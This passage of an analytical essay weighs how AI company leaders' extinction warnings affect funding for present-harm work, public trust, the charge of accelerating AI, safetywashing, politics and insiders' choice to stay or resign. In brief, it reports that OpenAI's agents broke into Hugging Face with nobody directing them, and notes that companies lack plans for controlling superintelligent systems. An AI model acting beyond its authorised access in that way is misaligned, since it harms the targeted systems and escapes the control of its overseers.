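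The foundations may not spend all of the $500 million they announced, and some of it may replace grants they would have made anyway. A new donor who might have supported DAIR could also hear a famous scientist's warning and support a safety group instead. Public lists of grants would not show this loss, because they don't include donations that were never made.

### A test that could settle the question

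A decisive study would have to make people divide something scarce, and would have to involve people who do so for a living. Suppose researchers recruited programme officers at foundations and sent each of them a monthly briefing on AI for a year. They would assign the officers at random to one of three versions:

- Some would read warnings of extinction from named company leaders and famous scientists.
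- Some would read the same arguments without the famous names.
- The rest would read about new AI products, to allow for the effect of hearing more about AI in general.

At the end of the year, every officer would divide $10,000 of real grant money among projects on extinction, projects on AI's present harms, and projects unrelated to AI. The researchers would register in advance that displacement means officers who read the warnings give less to present harms than officers who read about products. If the officers took the money for extinction from malaria or education instead, work on present AI harms would have lost no funding. Comparing the two groups that read about extinction would show how much the famous names matter.

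If the amounts officers gave to work on present harms typically differed from the average by about $2,000, the study would need roughly 250 officers in each of its three groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average fall of $500. That would require 750 officers and $7.5 million in grants, though most of the money would do some good whatever the result. There may not be 750 officers who fund this sort of work. Public officials are easier to find, since Hatz and colleagues twice persuaded about 500 local politicians to answer questions about AI. The officials could divide hearing slots instead of money.

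A similar test for the news could follow the experiment by King and colleagues. Outlets would run leaders' warnings only in randomly chosen weeks, and researchers would count the stories about fraud, bias or surveillance in each week. They should count front pages and broadcast minutes separately, because both are limited.

Both designs fix the amount people have to share out, so they would exaggerate displacement wherever warnings attract new money or create new institutions. For example, the experiment with programme officers could not have detected Musk's 2015 gift, because he was not dividing an existing budget. To cover such cases, researchers would also have to ask first-time donors what they would otherwise have done with the money, before the donors had a reason to give a flattering answer.

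## Benefits and costs of leaders' endorsements for AI safety work

Warnings of extinction could damage AI safety even if they don't affect work on present harms. When the head of an AI company endorses the concern, more people take it seriously, but they may also start to associate it with that company's commercial interests and political enemies.

### Respectability and open dissent

The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement wanted to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks. Leaders' endorsements can help because readers who can't judge the technical argument can still see who accepts it. Journalists used company leaders as evidence that the subject was respectable. Later that year, Semafor's *What we’ve learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* (2023) told readers who might find the idea absurd that the founders of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection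 had all called it plausible.

Scientists seem to have relied less on the company heads' endorsements. Most of the rise in researchers' support for safety work came before 2023. In an open letter to AI company staff, Bengio (2026) recalls that he played down his colleagues' arguments for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind when ChatGPT came out. But his case is a poor guide to junior researchers, because a doctoral student may need the backing of respected figures more than a Turing Award winner does.

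Company staff now speak much more openly about AI's risks. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about them, and all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Two years later, more than three-quarters of the early signatories of the pacing statement gave their names. When Jacob Coxon resigned that September, Evan Hubinger publicly backed him while remaining at Anthropic. Hubinger also said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, according to Fortune (2026).

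Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, treats this support from current staff as the difference between Coxon's resignation and earlier ones. However, one supporter, Joe Benton, whom Fortune lists among Anthropic's safety researchers, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he had left about two weeks before.

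Executives' endorsements explain only part of this new openness. The OpenAI employees who hid their names in 2024 did so a year after Sam Altman signed the extinction statement. By 2026, California's SB 53 protected some whistleblowers at large AI developers. Dario Amodei had also signed the pacing statement alongside his employees, which made it much safer for them to sign. Anthropic's staff signed at a higher rate than OpenAI's, perhaps because of Amodei's example or because Anthropic tends to hire people who worry about AI.

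### Promises that outsiders can enforce

Leaders who have called a danger grave are easier to embarrass into acting on it. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary promises to President Biden about testing and security, which Scientific American dismissed as "toothless". That September, Anthropic published a policy of holding back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year.

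But a company can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Reporters could compare the two versions and criticise the change, but nobody could make Anthropic keep the old policy.

SB 53 gives such promises some legal force. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. They can still weaken the framework, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of any material change. Companies had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily for two years, which made it hard for them to call the requirement unworkable and probably made the law easier to pass.

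Other claims of restraint remain difficult to check. Ghaffary reported that, after Coxon's resignation, OpenAI said it had recently slowed parts of its model development and paused some internal training because of safety concerns. Those are reasonable steps for a worried company, but outsiders had no schedule to compare them with.

### The acceleration charge

The most serious accusation is that warnings about AI led people to build it. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Both men had warned publicly about superhuman AI in the previous eight months, and in December they launched OpenAI with several others. Semafor also traces Musk's part in founding the company to his alarm around the time of the Puerto Rico conference.

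OpenAI's founders soon feared each other's power as well as Google's. In a 2017 email reproduced in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control" over human-level AI, and that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AI dictatorship. Someone who fears what a rival would do with the technology has a reason to build it first, and each new company then gives the others the same reason. Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Musk registered another AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the month he signed the letter calling for a pause.

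The warnings may have helped DeepMind too. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. In a February 2023 post reproduced by Smoking Robot (2023), a small newsletter, Altman claimed that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI is AI with roughly human abilities in all areas). But Yudkowsky has called for a total halt to development, with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary (TIME, 2023).

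Altman may have been teasing a critic, and he had an interest in presenting OpenAI as the heir to its best-known opponent's ideas. But he had also taken part in the decision he was describing. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds many AI safety groups, invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic, so the evidence for the charge is not limited to one post. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accuses people who warn of extinction of doing their best to speed up AI.

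Safety-minded researchers contributed technical work as well as money. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj, a blogger who supports effective altruism, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Amodei and Paul Christiano helped invent as a way of making AI do what people want. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This method helped turn programs that only continued text into useful assistants such as ChatGPT. At OpenAI, Amodei also pushed to train the company's next language model on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, although some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually.

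The blogger admits that all this might have happened anyway. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had its own capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out. Someone would probably have built such systems without OpenAI, but perhaps a year or more later and with less of a race. The charge is also much stronger against the arguments that persuaded founders before 2016 than against the extinction statement, since DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already existed when their leaders signed it.

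### Marcus on the "own goal"

Gary Marcus extends the accusation to the years after ChatGPT. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety, but in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* he argues that people who said human-level AI was imminent gave the companies free publicity and made them far more powerful than they deserved to be. He thinks the same talk persuaded the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. In early 2026, Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in control. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, turned instead to Altman, who signed what Marcus calls a weak contract full of loopholes.

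Marcus takes part of his explanation from the writer Casey Mock, who argues that campaigners expected officials to respond sensibly to a careful argument and did not ask what this particular government would do with a technology they had described as decisive for history. A politician who hears that AI could overpower humanity may want to own it rather than restrain it.

Marcus says only that hype "perhaps" explains Hegseth's aggression. The Pentagon had already been using Anthropic's models, so officials could form their own opinion of them. Marcus's view that the models are oversold also looks less plausible now. In a passage from summer 2025 that he reprints, he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted without human intervention. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them. But Mock's point about governments does not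 depend on the models being weak, because a government has more to gain by controlling more capable models.

### What counts as "safety"

Training on human feedback also shows how broadly companies can use the word "safety". The same technique can stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent and from being rude to customers. A company has a commercial reason to prevent rudeness, yet it can describe all of this training as safety work.

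In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, researchers including Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, compared the general ability of a large group of language models with their results on safety tests. They gave each model a single ability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Results on many of the safety tests rose with general ability, including results on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could therefore report progress on TruthfulQA simply by releasing a more capable model.

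Defining safety broadly does have advantages, because product teams have money and computing power that academics lack, and a method can both make money and reduce risk. But when a company announces how many people work on safety, the useful number is how many of them it employs only because people fear a catastrophe. Companies do not publish that number, and it would be hard to calculate honestly.

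### Reputation and trust

By late 2023, some writers had begun to say that the industry had promoted concern about extinction. CMSWire accepted that the people predicting doom might have reached their conclusions in good faith, but thought that companies with plenty to gain had played a large part in making those conclusions prominent. Its main example was the signatures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on the extinction statement.

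People who worried about AI also took the blame when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it, but many people assumed that fear of AI was the real reason. Almost all of the staff threatened to resign, and Altman was back within five days. Semafor argued that the affair had made it easy to mock the whole movement. It quoted Zvi Mowshowitz, who reported that sceptics expected the affair to discredit concern about AI safety forever. That prediction failed, since the share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of extinction has kept rising.

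Marcus and Phillips both invoke the boy who cried wolf. Phillips takes the fable to mean that false alarms leave people slow to react when the wolf comes, which is a reason to examine the evidence for each alarm rather than assume there are no wolves. The response to Coxon's resignation suggests that repetition alone does not wear people out. Fortune counts his resignation, together with the support it drew, as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety at the leading laboratories since 2023. One researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had left Anthropic only that February, warning that the "world is in peril". Yet Coxon drew a far larger response than his predecessors, helped by the summer's security breaches.

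Trust in the executives may be declining faster than belief in the danger. In the Engagious focus groups, conservatives found the Hugging Face breach persuasive but the executives' warnings unpersuasive. Bengio, who agrees with the executives about the danger, complains that they have often spoken about it but done too little to address it.

### Attacks from the right and the left

In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulation that suited it, and blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting startups. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about his fear of what AI was becoming. Amodei replied a week later with a list of policies on which Anthropic and the administration agreed.

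Anthropic's lobbying record gives the accusation only limited support, but the accusation could do political damage even if it was unfair. Officials could use it to reject a proposal because of who they thought wanted it, as they did in May 2026 with the draft order on early access to new models. A warning from a professor with no ties to a company would have been harder to dismiss as a business strategy.

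Conservatives responded to Coxon in different ways. The Daily Wire described his interviews as a pitch for regulation at home and abroad. But Fox News gave him airtime to make the case, and the Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress on AI.

The left was just as divided. In the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, Phillips quotes the British author Richard Seymour, who called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public-relations game that technology bosses had played for more than a decade. Nathan Robinson, an American magazine publisher, asked how AI would kill everyone. That is a fair question for the signatories of a 22-word statement, which named the danger without explaining how it would arise. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar distrust the companies but believe the warning. Their proposed ban on superintelligence would restrict the firms that Seymour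 accuses of inventing the threat.

These disputes had not produced a clear split between the parties' voters by September 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey from 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Politico's poll a year later found similar fears of extinction in both parties. Among the local officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed, the partisan gap in support for regulating AI fell from 32 points in 2022 to 16 in 2023.

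The parties differ more over whom to trust to regulate AI. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to do so effectively, although the gap may simply reflect which party held the White House.

Republican and Democratic voters could still divide over AI. Americans gradually divided over climate change as their political leaders took opposing positions. Trump called fears of AI a hoax on 14 September, midway through Politico's three days of interviews, and few respondents can have had time to adopt his view. However, both Republican and Democratic states have passed laws on chatbots, and one of the three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act is a Republican.

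### Whether to leave the companies

People who are equally worried about the danger disagree about whether they should work for AI companies. In his letter of 8 October, Bengio urged employees who truly put safety first to leave. He argues that the companies' safety work does too little to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. A week earlier, he had addressed the UN Security Council alongside Altman and Amodei, whose speeches he found very similar to his own. Altman told the council, "We have a choice in front of us," but Bengio does not think the heads of the big laboratories act as if they believe that.

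He also rejects two common reasons for staying in the race: that America must build self-improving AI before China does, and that each company is the only one that would use it morally. In his view, no company or country is prepared to build such systems safely, and regulation will not arrive in time. He concedes that company staff have far more information and resources than the public. He has an interest in their decision because he runs LawZero, a non-profit that needs researchers and aims to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work.

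Coxon gives a hostile but recognisable summary of the case for staying at Anthropic. Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company's staff understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly", so they must build the technology themselves. He calls this hubris, arguing that trying to solve alignment at speed makes sense only if one is extremely confident that no better course exists. Hubinger replied that Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not on track to find one. Someone who believes that superintelligence is coming regardless could take this as a reason to stay and help.

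Insiders have had some influence. For example, objections from OpenAI's staff led Brockman to withdraw a political donation. The attempt to remove Altman in 2023 is less encouraging, because the board lost even though it had the legal power to dismiss him. But the staff won that dispute by threatening to leave, and the same threat over safety could be as powerful if enough employees made it. People who resign one at a time give up that leverage.

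The effect of a resignation also depends on who resigns. Coxon helped to train new models, so his departure slightly reduced the effort going into making them more capable. A safety researcher's departure does not slow a company down in the same way, and it could reduce the share of employees who put safety first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of a company's 1,000 employees put safety first and 200 of them resign. If only one in ten of their replacements feels the same way, the share falls from 30 to 12 percent. The 200 could still do more good elsewhere, but the safety-minded employees who stayed would have fewer allies in an argument about whether to release a model.

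Some people have looked for a position in between. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September while saying that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Benton left Anthropic for the outside evaluator METR because he thinks competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach partly through luck. At METR he can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.
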